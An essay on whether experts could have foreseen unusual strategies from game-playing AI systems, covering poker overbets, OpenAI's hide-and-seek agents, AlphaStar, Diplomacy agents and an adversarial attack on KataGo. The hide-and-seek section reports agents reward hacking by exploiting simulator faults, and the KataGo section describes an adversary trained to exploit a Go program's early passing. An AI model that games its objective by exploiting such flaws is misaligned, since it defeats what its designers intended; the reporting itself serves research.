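A much smaller game, with only one betting round, shows when overbets work. The pot contains $100. Anna holds either the best possible hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Ben's hand beats only the worthless one. Anna can check (bet nothing), in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet b times the pot. If she bets, Ben can call or fold but not raise.

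If Anna never bets, she wins half the time and collects $50 on average. To do better, she has to bet her good hands and bluff with some of the bad ones.

- Anna's bluffs: When Ben calls, he gains 1 + b pots against a bluff and loses b against the best hand. Anna makes him indifferent between calling and folding by betting all her good hands and a share b/(1 + b) of her bad ones.
- Ben's calls: A bluff gains one pot if Ben folds and loses b if he calls. Ben makes Anna indifferent about bluffing by calling with probability 1/(1 + b).

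These two strategies form an equilibrium. Anna's bluffs then earn nothing on average, while her good hands earn the pot plus b whenever Ben calls. Her average return, measured in pots, is

½ × [1 + b/(1 + b)]

| Anna's bet | Share of bad hands she bluffs | How often Ben calls | Anna's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | $50 |
| $50 (half the pot) | 33% | 67% | $67 |
| $100 (the pot) | 50% | 50% | $75 |
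| $200 | 67% | 33% | $83 |
| $1,000 | 91% | 9% | $95 |
| $2,000 (20 times the pot) | 95% | 5% | $98 |

Anna's return rises with the size of her bet. Ben calls larger bets less often, but he loses more when he calls with the worse hand, and his extra folds let her bluff more.

The calculation also shows why professionals had reason to distrust overbets. If Anna bets $2,000 only with her good hands, Ben can always fold, and she averages $50. If she bets it with every hand, Ben can always call, and she still averages $50. When only a quarter of her hands are good, she averages $25 by never betting and about $49 by bluffing at the right rate, but she loses an average of $975 per hand if she bets $2,000 every time and Ben always calls. Professionals had mostly seen this reckless kind of overbetting, and they were right that it loses money.

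This game assumes that Ben never has the better hand when Anna's is good, which is an important departure from real poker. Suppose instead that he beats her good hand with probability q. He always calls with such a hand, and he calls with his other hands just often enough to keep his overall calling frequency at 1/(1 + b). Anna now wins an average of 1 + b/(1 + b) − q(1 + 2b) pots with a good hand. Her most profitable bet is 1/√(2q) − 1 times the pot, which is 4 times the pot if q is 2% but only 1.5 times if q is 8%. If q is above 12.5%, she should not overbet. This agrees with Brown's remark that overbets work in the right spots and with the right balance of hands.

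### What a forecaster could have known beforehand

Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman had already analysed games of this kind in their 2006 book *The Mathematics of Poker*. A forecaster could have used such a game to predict the kind of novelty, namely that a program close to equilibrium would overbet when it held either a very strong hand or a bluff and its opponent was unlikely to have anything better.

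Claudico, whose developers had computed its strategy by similar methods, also provided direct evidence. After the 2015 match, Spice and Watts reported that it sometimes bet ten times the pot. Doug Polk, one of the professionals, said that a person just wouldn't bet $19,000 to win $700. The Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) also described these oversized bets. Les and Kim had both played in that match, so they had good reason to expect such bets from Claudico's successor. Claudico's loss had made its overbets look like mistakes, but the one-street game gave reason to think that the basic idea was sound and that a stronger program would keep it.

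Before the 2017 match, Sandholm told Spice in *Upping the Ante* that Libratus "will make many types of weird moves — we know that already". He also said it would sometimes limp, which means entering a hand by calling instead of raising. Both predictions came true, but most of the strategy existed by then, so he was partly reporting what he had already seen. He gave no probabilities and didn't mention overbets.

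Predicting particular bets would have been far harder. Claudico's strategy filled about two terabytes, more than its developers could analyse, and its play often puzzled them as much as it did the professionals. A forecaster would have needed to repeat much of Libratus's pre-match calculation, which took about 15 million processor-core hours, to predict when it would bet 20 times the pot and with which cards.

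The one-street game also doesn't explain some of what Libratus did. Libratus made some bets of a tenth of the pot, but in this game a smaller bet always earns Anna less. The game can't explain limping either, because it has only one betting round. Choosing this game is easier now that we know what happened. A forecaster who had picked a game in which the opponent often held strong cards would have predicted smaller bets.

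It is also unclear how much the overbets contributed to the victory. Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program. The blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (±15). With the detailed calculations made during play, Libratus won by 63 (±28). This comparison shows the value of the calculations but does not isolate the effect of the overbets. The best evidence for the overbets is that professionals adopted them. Brown said in 2023 that they had become much more popular in high-stakes poker, though he is not a neutral source because he co-developed Libratus.

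This way of forecasting works when the rules are known, the game is zero-sum and a smaller version keeps the feature that matters. A single-round version of poker works for studying bet size because, as in the full game, larger bets win more when called but are called less often. Go has no obvious smaller version that keeps what made move 37 work.

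## Hide-and-seek, 2019: tool use and simulator faults

In 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which simulated agents learned hide-and-seek by playing against each other. The agents were not rewarded for using tools, but they learned to build shelters out of boxes, climb over walls with ramps and, much later, ride on top of the boxes. A forecaster could study the habits of expert Go and poker players, but this version of hide-and-seek had no experts because OpenAI had just invented it. The designers, who had chosen every object and written the rules of movement, were best placed to predict how the agents would play.

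### The game and the training

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game for one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena holds three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps, and its walls and rooms change from game to game. Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. After that, the hiders earn +1 per step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points.

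Each agent is a simulated sphere that can apply a force to itself to move or turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Apart from the penalty for straying, the contest between the teams is zero-sum, but teammates share their rewards and have to cooperate. For example, hiders building a shelter often each fetched their own box.

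All the agents shared one policy, a small neural network with 1.6 million parameters, trained through self-play. The standard set-up needed 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the fourth of the six strategies described below. When the researchers used a quarter of the usual amount of play or less for each update, the agents never reached it. A laboratory with less computing power could therefore have run the same game without seeing the later strategies.

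### Six strategies in order

| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared | Designers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run | Early in training | Predicted |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million | Predicted |
| Seekers push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in | 100 million | Not surprised |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million | Not surprised, and expected nothing further |
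| Seekers ride a box to the shelter | 380 million | Surprised |
| Hiders lock the boxes before building | 458 million | Surprised |

The last episode count and the reactions to the first four strategies come from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The article reports that the team had predicted chasing, hiding and forts. It reports only that no one was surprised by the use of ramps and the defence against them, which is a weaker claim because people are often unsurprised by things they never predicted. The designers' expectations were also published after the experiment, without probabilities, so none of them is a forecast recorded in advance.

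Baker and colleagues originally believed that defending against ramps would be the last stage, but about 270 million episodes after that defence appeared, the seekers found a use for the locked ramps. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box, which is too high to climb directly. It then grabs the box under it, "surfs" to the shelter and jumps in. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well as the ramps during the preparation phase. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider.

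Anyone who stopped training at 300 million episodes would have reported four strategies and probably concluded that there were no more to find. The researchers have since published a forecast that strategies in this environment "likely will not surpass the six modes" they found, but they were wrong when they made the same judgement about the fourth strategy.

### How the agents exploited the simulator

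OpenAI wrote that the agents had found some strategies "we did not know our environment supported". Several of them are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that meets the stated objective but not the designers' intent.

Box surfing works because of how the agents move. A real person who stands on a box and tries to pull it along pushes it backwards with their feet, so the forces largely cancel. In the simulator, the movement action applies a force F to the agent from outside, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Grabbing binds the agent to the box. In a simplified account, the two then accelerate together at

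(F − friction) / (mass of agent + mass of box)

and the box slides across the floor with its rider on top. Dharna and colleagues call this a bug in the physics simulator, but OpenAI's explanation locates the cause in the movement rule, which was the designers' own choice. Opinions also differ on whether it was unwelcome. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting when it happened, while his paper includes it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future research should prevent.

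Two other exploits were closer to faults in MuJoCo, the physics engine that calculated how objects moved and collided. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them, according to OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced.

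An earlier version had no outer walls. The hiders picked up a wall-like object, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran backwards forever. The designers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won with this strategy, whereas OpenAI's list says endless running happened only "in rare cases" when there was no penalty. The accounts may describe different versions. In later tests without walls, Baker and colleagues found that agents playing one against one never progressed beyond having the hiders run away behind boxes, while teams of one to three still reached the fourth strategy.

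### What the designers could have foreseen

A careful reader of the rules could have predicted shelter-building, ramp use and ramp-locking before training began. Hiders score by blocking the seekers' view, boxes block it, and the hiders have 96 steps to move and lock them. Once there is a wall to cross, the seekers have a reason to use a ramp. The hiders can prevent this by locking the ramps away, because only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

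The same reasoning failed in another game that Baker and colleagues tried. The seekers collected food pellets scattered over the middle of the arena, and the hiders lost points for every pellet collected. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. The hiders did build, but around the seekers. During the preparation phase, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes, which "was completely surprising" to the researchers. In hindsight, this plan is more efficient, since two boxes can trap both seekers and a wall around most of the food would have taken many more.

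Small changes in the layout could also decide whether an expected strategy appeared. In a third game, food kept reappearing at random places in a central square, and hiders could eat it only while out of sight. When the square was a sixth of the arena's width, the hiders learned to build a fort around all of it after about 15 billion time steps of training. At a fifth of the width, they needed 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. A forecast of "a fort around the food" would have been right only for the two smaller squares, and reading the rules would not have shown at what size the strategy would change.

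Running away forever was an easier strategy to foresee. The arena had no boundary, and the hiders had a head start and a portable screen, so they only had to keep pace with the seekers. The designers could have foreseen this by asking what would happen if the hiders never stopped running.

Predicting box surfing would have required a closer look at the simulator. An auditor could have tested the agent's actions in unusual positions. Three actions, each on or off, make eight combinations, and trying every combination on the floor, on a ramp, on a box and in mid-air takes 32 checks. In one of these checks, an agent moves while grabbing the box under its feet, which would probably have revealed that agents could drive boxes around. The auditor could then have made a forecast at the third level, that seekers would ride boxes to get over walls.

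It is less clear how much confidence that forecast would have deserved. The full manoeuvre takes several steps in the right order, and the agents needed hundreds of millions of episodes to find it. An audit can show that a strategy is possible, but not whether agents will find it in the training time available. The audit might also have found a dozen other quirks that the agents never used. Nobody has published a list of this simulator's quirks, so we can't tell what share of them became strategies.

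Reading the rules would not have revealed that ramps could go through walls, because no rule allowed it. A stress test would be more useful. An auditor could push every object into the walls and corners at many angles and speeds, then check whether anything has left the arena. This kind of systematic search can find a fault without predicting who might benefit from it or how, which may be enough for a designer who wants to fix the simulator.

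In at least one case, designers inferred a possible strategy from a movement rule before training. The agents in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) could more or less fly. The designers realised that the agents might go over the walls, which would make ramps useless, so they gave the hiders doorways and windows to block instead. This strategy was easier to predict than box surfing, and because the designers changed the arena, they never found out whether the agents would have used it.

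By 2019 the second level of forecast, that the agents would do something their designers had not thought of, was fairly safe. A 2018 collection of anecdotes from simulated evolution, which Baker's team cites, had described many programs that exploited their simulators. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, asked in Quanta Magazine whether hide-and-seek should surprise anyone after similar results in video games.

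### Whether the skills transferred

Baker and colleagues tested whether skills such as building shelters carried over from hide-and-seek to five new tasks that used the same kinds of objects and actions. They trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each task and compared them with agents starting from scratch and with agents that had already trained by count-based exploration, which rewards visits to rarely seen situations.

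| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploration agents |
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

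The last result is the most informative, because these agents had already built shelters over many millions of episodes. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game for a little extra training to separate them. Most of the comparisons rest on only three training runs per method. Even so, the results suggest that an impressive strategy in one task is a poor basis for predicting what a system will do in a new one.

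The team identified the six strategies by watching games, measuring how far agents moved boxes and ramps, and counting how many they locked. They warn that judging progress by watching will become intractable as environments grow. Scores are a poor substitute for watching. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against box surfing, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Someone following only the reward would have missed the new strategy. Ratings such as Elo can show that a policy beats its predecessors, but not whether it has learned a new skill or improved an existing one. Statistics on object movement help only if researchers have already thought of the right behaviour to measure.

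### Pretrained agents in the same game

If the strategies come from the environment, a very different kind of learner should also find them. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents built on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already learned from a vast amount of human-made material. One hider played one seeker, and the hider prepared the arena before the seeker took its turn. These agents saw only first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs, whereas OpenAI's 2019 agents received the exact positions of the objects they could see.

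The agents learned by keeping notes. After each round of five games, each side reviewed what it had done and seen, and added short lessons to an initially empty "playbook" that it received in the next round. By round 4, hiders were moving panels to block an entrance, and by round 10, seekers were using a ramp to cross walls. One seeker fell short on its first jump, moved the ramp closer and tried again. These milestones took at most 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million episodes in 2019.

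Chi and colleagues caution that these figures are not a direct ratio of learning efficiency, although their abstract presents the contrast as a substantial gain. The 2019 agents started with random behaviour and had to discover what walls and ramps were useful for, whereas a pretrained model starts with some of this knowledge and mainly has to learn to act on it.

Other evidence points to the environment. In a simpler arena with a single room, OpenAI's agents went through the same first four strategies, except that they could not lock the ramp and dragged it into the room instead. *AutoDIME* (2022) reports the same four phases in a slightly modified version of that arena, where a "teacher" program chose the starting positions of the boxes and ramps. However, the detailed progression it shows comes from a single training run.

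Baker and colleagues trained agents in OpenAI's simulator by count-based exploration, without the hide-and-seek contest. These agents moved boxes around without apparent purpose and did not build shelters. The contest between hiders and seekers made the boxes and ramps useful. Shelters and ramp-climbing therefore seem to follow from the objects and the objective together, and a forecaster can examine both before training. The learning method determines how soon a system finds these strategies, or whether it finds them at all.

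The AgentGarten result supports only the part of this claim that concerns shelters and ramps. The paper does not report hiders locking the ramps away or any agent riding a box, and its turn-taking game may have given the agents less reason to try. The paper describes one recorded run. The model's training data may also have included accounts of OpenAI's well-known experiment, in which case the model did not find the strategies independently. A better test would put pretrained agents in an arena with an odd movement rule that nobody has written about, and see whether they exploit it or keep to strategies that would work in the real world.

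## StarCraft II and Diplomacy, 2019 to 2022: where self-play alone fell short

StarCraft II and Diplomacy suggest that self-play alone is not enough in every game with a clear winner, although it had produced strong and unfamiliar play in backgammon, Go, poker and hide-and-seek. In StarCraft II, a fast computer war game, an agent trained without human games hardly learned to play. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, self-taught agents played well with copies of themselves but badly with other players. Researchers addressed both problems by keeping the agents close to human play, and the resulting systems still did things that experts found strange.

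### Why AlphaStar began with human games

StarCraft II players gather resources, construct buildings and raise an army to destroy the opponent's buildings. They choose one of three races with different units, see only part of the map, and act in real time. A match between two players is zero-sum, so in theory self-play should suit it as well as it suits Go. In practice, the game's size makes self-play difficult. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and the result of a game came only after thousands of actions.

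In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Aircraft might work better, but the agent would have to build the right structures, produce the aircraft and learn to control them. An agent that does only part of this wastes resources and loses more often, so training pushes it back towards ground units.

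A rough calculation shows how rarely an agent would find such a plan by chance. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a January post about an early version, each agent experienced up to 200 years of play, or about 10 million ten-minute games. Suppose a new plan pays off only after five unusual choices, and the agent makes each of them in one game out of 100. All five would occur in one game in 10 billion, so the agent would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing the plan during training. If the plan needed only three such choices, the agent would see it about ten times.

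DeepMind therefore began by training networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The resulting agent played better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then trained agents further with reinforcement learning, using two methods to keep human strategies in use. The first penalised agents whenever their action probabilities moved away from the imitation network's. The second, used in some games, gave them extra reward for following a plan from a human game, such as the order in which a player had produced the first 20 buildings and units.

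### Cycling and the league

Even an agent that knows many strategies can keep cycling through them, as in rock-paper-scissors. StarCraft's units balance in roughly the same way, so army A may beat army B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. An agent that keeps switching to whichever army beats its last one defeats its predecessor every time without improving. Cycling can also eliminate promising strategies, because an agent stops practising a strategy once it abandons it. A strategy that takes a long time to perfect may therefore look worse than it is and disappear.

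One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against all past versions equally. This wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. AlphaStar mostly chose its past opponents with probability proportional to

(1 − w)^p

where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent, and a larger p concentrates training on the hardest ones. If p is 2 and the agent beats three old versions 95%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays about 0.3%, 28% and 72% of these games against them, respectively.

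DeepMind also trained agents to find weaknesses, in a group it called a league. Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. Three "main exploiters" looked for flaws in the main agents' play by training against them, and six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network, which encouraged them to find different weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an October post about the final version, compares an exploiter to a friend who helps a player practise by exposing the player's flaws and doesn't need to beat anyone else.

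The league ran for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. Across the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million three-way cycles that involved an exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone. Part of this difference arose because three exploiters trained alongside each main agent. Still, newer main agents consistently beat older ones, which suggests that they were improving and not just cycling.

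### Results without human data or the league

Vinyals and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table shows ratings on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, the game's own "Very Easy" bot scores 418 and its "Elite" bot scores 603.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
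| Human start, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human plans | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters (the full league) | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent finished far below the "Very Easy" bot. An agent that started from human play and then trained further scored only 84 points higher than pure imitation, while adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. The agent therefore needed both human strategies to start from and an incentive to keep using them during training.

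The exploiters added 284 points, much less than the human data, but had a larger effect on the league as a whole. The researchers measured how well a league's best mixture of players would do against a rival league's best mixture, and this figure rose from 6% with main agents alone to 62% with both kinds of exploiter. Agents could also forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves with little effect on their ratings. An agent that trained only against its current self reached 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for one that also faced past versions. Yet its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other agent.

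DeepMind concluded in its October post that a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex game. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it used one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. OpenAI Five had learned Dota 2, a game of similar complexity, without any human games, although its designers gave it frequent hand-made rewards. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes both those rewards and the past opponents. It claims superhuman play in a real-time strategy game, but the game is light enough to train on a single graphics processor. So self-play probably failed in StarCraft II because the game was too long and complicated for the available training, and much more training might change the result.

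### What professionals found unfamiliar

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Wünsch was not playing his usual race, and the program could observe every visible unit without moving a camera. Komincz later beat a prototype that had to use the camera. The final version also had to use a camera and had stricter limits on its speed. It played anonymously on the game's official server and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. This test did not measure how it would fare against people who could study it over many games.

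After his defeat, Wünsch said AlphaStar had used strategies he hadn't thought of. DeepMind mentions that the early version began, late in training, to produce more workers than a base would normally have and to sacrifice two aircraft called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers. Agents had favoured risky quick attacks early in training but later dropped them, so anyone who based a forecast on the first few days would have predicted the wrong style of play.

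Another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, called the final version's play "unimaginably unusual". Komincz, by contrast, was surprised that the early version played in such a human style. These comments are fairly weak evidence because DeepMind published them, Wünsch was a co-author of the research paper, and the other two had advised the team. DeepMind could have measured unfamiliarity directly, since its imitation network estimated how likely a human was to take each action. For AlphaGo, a similar network gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would play move 37, but there is no comparable figure for anything AlphaStar did.

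### Why Diplomacy has many equilibria

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. Players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. In the "no-press" version, also called Gunboat Diplomacy, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their orders.

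The seven players' scores in Diplomacy always add up to the same total, so the game as a whole is zero-sum. But any two players can gain together at the expense of the others, so an alliance works like a general-sum game. The guarantee that made an equilibrium strategy safe in heads-up poker does not apply.

Suppose France and Germany want to attack a common neighbour, either in the north or in the south. France moves and Germany supports. The attack succeeds only if both choose the same direction, in which case both gain. Both choosing north is one equilibrium and both choosing south is another, and the rules favour neither. If a few northern attacks happen to succeed early in self-play, training makes both players more likely to choose north. Northern attacks then succeed more often, until both copies of the agent always choose north. An agent from another training run may have learned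 south just as firmly, in which case the two agents' joint attacks will fail every time.

A long game contains many choices like this. Ten of them allow 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of conventions. If chance decides each one, two separately trained agents have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten. People also have conventions, and an agent that has never seen a human game has no way to learn which ones they use.

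### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. One neural network proposed orders and another estimated the players' final scores. On each turn, DORA computed an approximate equilibrium over a shortlist of orders, using regrets much as Libratus had. To find good orders outside the shortlist, it changed the orders of neighbouring units in its best plans and kept the changes that improved the expected score.

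The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules as the full game but no alliances. Top players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. Over 26 games, DORA averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck, and it won all 13 of its games as Austria. Self-play from scratch therefore worked in a game where a player often has more than 10^20 possible actions per turn. However, a program trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of the time.

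In the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. Equal players would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, combined a one-turn search with networks trained on human games. The "human-start agent" in the table also learned from human games, then improved through self-play while still choosing from orders that its model of human play proposed.

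| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot almost always failed against six copies of DORA, and so did the much stronger human-start agent, which would be unlikely if DORA were simply weak. The last two rows are the clearest evidence of incompatible conventions, because both agents came from the same algorithm and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Two runs are enough to show that strength in self-play need not carry over to new partners, though not how many such equilibria there are. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that racing agents trained together learned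 to coordinate, but that this coordination broke down with unfamiliar partners.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing power would not solve this problem. For example, they say, agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. Starting from human play is not enough either, because agents that did so and then trained freely became steadily worse at predicting human moves. AlphaStar similarly gained little from a human start without the penalty.

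The researchers therefore kept a model of human play in the objective throughout training. Each player maximises

ũ = u − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, π is its policy, and τ is the "anchor" policy, a fixed network trained to predict human orders. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from τ:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)], summed over all actions a

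It is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. After a long enough search, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the average score the action would have earned in the search.

Suppose Germany has two plans. People choose the army plan 95% of the time, and it has an expected score of 20%. They choose the fleet plan 5% of the time, and it has an expected score of 25%. If λ is 0.01, the odds of choosing the fleet plan are

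(0.05/0.95) × exp(0.05/0.01) = 7.8

which makes its probability 89%. A heavier penalty reverses the choice.

| λ | Probability of fleet plan | Advantage in score needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 29 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 89% | 2.9 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% | 0.03 percentage points |

The last column, λ × log(0.95/0.05), shows how much better an unfamiliar action would have to be before the agent preferred it. If people chose the fleet plan only once in 10,000 games, this margin would rise to 9.2 percentage points at λ = 0.01. A forecaster who knew λ and had the human model could therefore estimate the margin for an unfamiliar action.

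The researchers' agent, Diplodocus, used different weights for other players and for itself. After the first turn, it assumed a mixture of weights between 0.0001 and 0.1 for other players, with some staying close to human habits and others mostly pursuing points, and it used 0.0001 for its own orders. At that weight, even a plan that humans would choose with a probability of 1 in 10,000 needs an advantage of only 0.09 percentage points. The penalty therefore kept Diplodocus's expectations of other people realistic while leaving it fairly free to surprise them. However, it considered no more than 30 of the most likely orders from its own trained network on each turn.

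### The tournament against people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, called High and Low after the smaller of the two penalty weights used in their training. They also tested DORA and BRBot, which was trained to exploit the human model. Each of the four agents played 50 games against six people, drawn from 62 participants who ranged from beginners to experts. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. The researchers paid them by the hour to give them less reason to collude.

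Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo with an average score of 27%. A person came second with 25%, and Diplodocus-Low came third with 26%. BRBot ranked sixth and DORA 32nd, with 13%. DORA's result in games with people confirmed what the 2021 experiments with human-like programs had suggested.

The ranking of the top players is much less certain. Diplodocus-High's average score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the person in second place played only 13 games. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not prove that Diplodocus plays better than the best humans. A contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

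Three experts then reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about Diplodocus-Low. One called it exceptional, and another thought some of its moves were stronger than anything a person would play. The third called it "very weak" because it kept abandoning its position for "questionable adventures". Each expert saw different games, which may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a forecast that experts will find a new strategy both unfamiliar and good could be judged right or wrong depending on which expert reviews it.

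### Unfamiliar play that survived the penalty

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player, described two of Diplodocus's strangest strategies to Dharna and colleagues. Zijlstra had worked on Cicero, a related system that negotiates in language.

Germany's players traditionally rely on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game and sent them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking Germany's weak western border. Most French players didn't attack, because they didn't think a Germany with so many fleets was a threat.

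In another game, Diplodocus played England and gave up its entire homeland. A player who does this can't build new units, and experienced players normally defend their home centres. Diplodocus moved its forces to areas that were easier to hold, later recaptured its homeland and finished in a very strong position.

Zijlstra believes that experienced players, including himself, could probably raise their average results by copying the German opening. He still doesn't use the full version because he dislikes throwing away a game that he would otherwise have done well in. He did adopt a milder idea, which is to move towards safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia when under attack instead of concentrating on his home centres. His account explains well how the strategies worked, but it is from memory and doesn't count how often they failed. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agents took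 such risks because they maximised average reward, whereas people often give more weight to the worst outcome.

The scoring system also encouraged this. A player's score in a drawn game is the square of their supply centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Suppose a player can either keep five centres safely or take an even chance of ending with ten or none, which also averages five, while the other six players share the rest equally. Keeping five centres scores 15%. The gamble scores 51% half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of about 26%.

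### What a forecaster could have known

A forecaster could have predicted that self-play from random moves would fail in StarCraft II with a limited training budget, because the reward came only at the end, a successful plan took hundreds or thousands of steps, and a half-finished new plan usually made the agent play worse. These facts were available before training, although DeepMind published its explanation afterwards. Expert surveys had estimated when a program would succeed at StarCraft, but those dates gave no information about how it would play. Without running the experiments, it would have been difficult to predict how much human data would help.

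In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a Diplomacy agent on human games and then by self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues later noted that it did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people. In October 2021, they wrote that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman play in the seven-player game. They gave no probability, but they published this warning before DORA's poor result against people.

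A forecaster can also test for incompatible conventions without human players by training the same system twice and mixing the two sets of agents. If scores fall sharply, as DORA's did, the agents have learned arbitrary conventions and will probably fail with outsiders. The test doesn't show which conventions people use.

The scoring formula supported a forecast at the third level that Diplodocus would take risks experienced players avoid. That is easier to see after hearing Zijlstra's account, and the size of the effect depends on how the other players are assumed to divide their centres. Predicting the German fleet opening would have been much harder. It worked because French players did not see fleets as a threat, which a forecaster could not have learned from the rules or the scoring formula.

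## KataGo, 2022: a superhuman Go program with an unforeseen weakness

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, November 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The best adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting far above human level, although the adversary itself played so badly that a beginner could beat it. Its winning strategy, which Go experts did not use, exposed a major weakness in a program that professionals had used for years to analyse their own games.

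### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned through self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and like AlphaGo it combines neural-network judgements with search. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

Wang and colleagues trained a new network by having it play against frozen versions of KataGo, which could not learn. The new network started with random play and learned only from its own side of each game. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

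The first adversary exploited how the game ends. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo trained with, a computer then scores the board as it stands. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory, which cancelled the points there. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of the games. Two people would have agreed to remove the stray stones, so some observers thought KataGo had lost on a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it lost under the rules it had trained on. The attack failed once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely.

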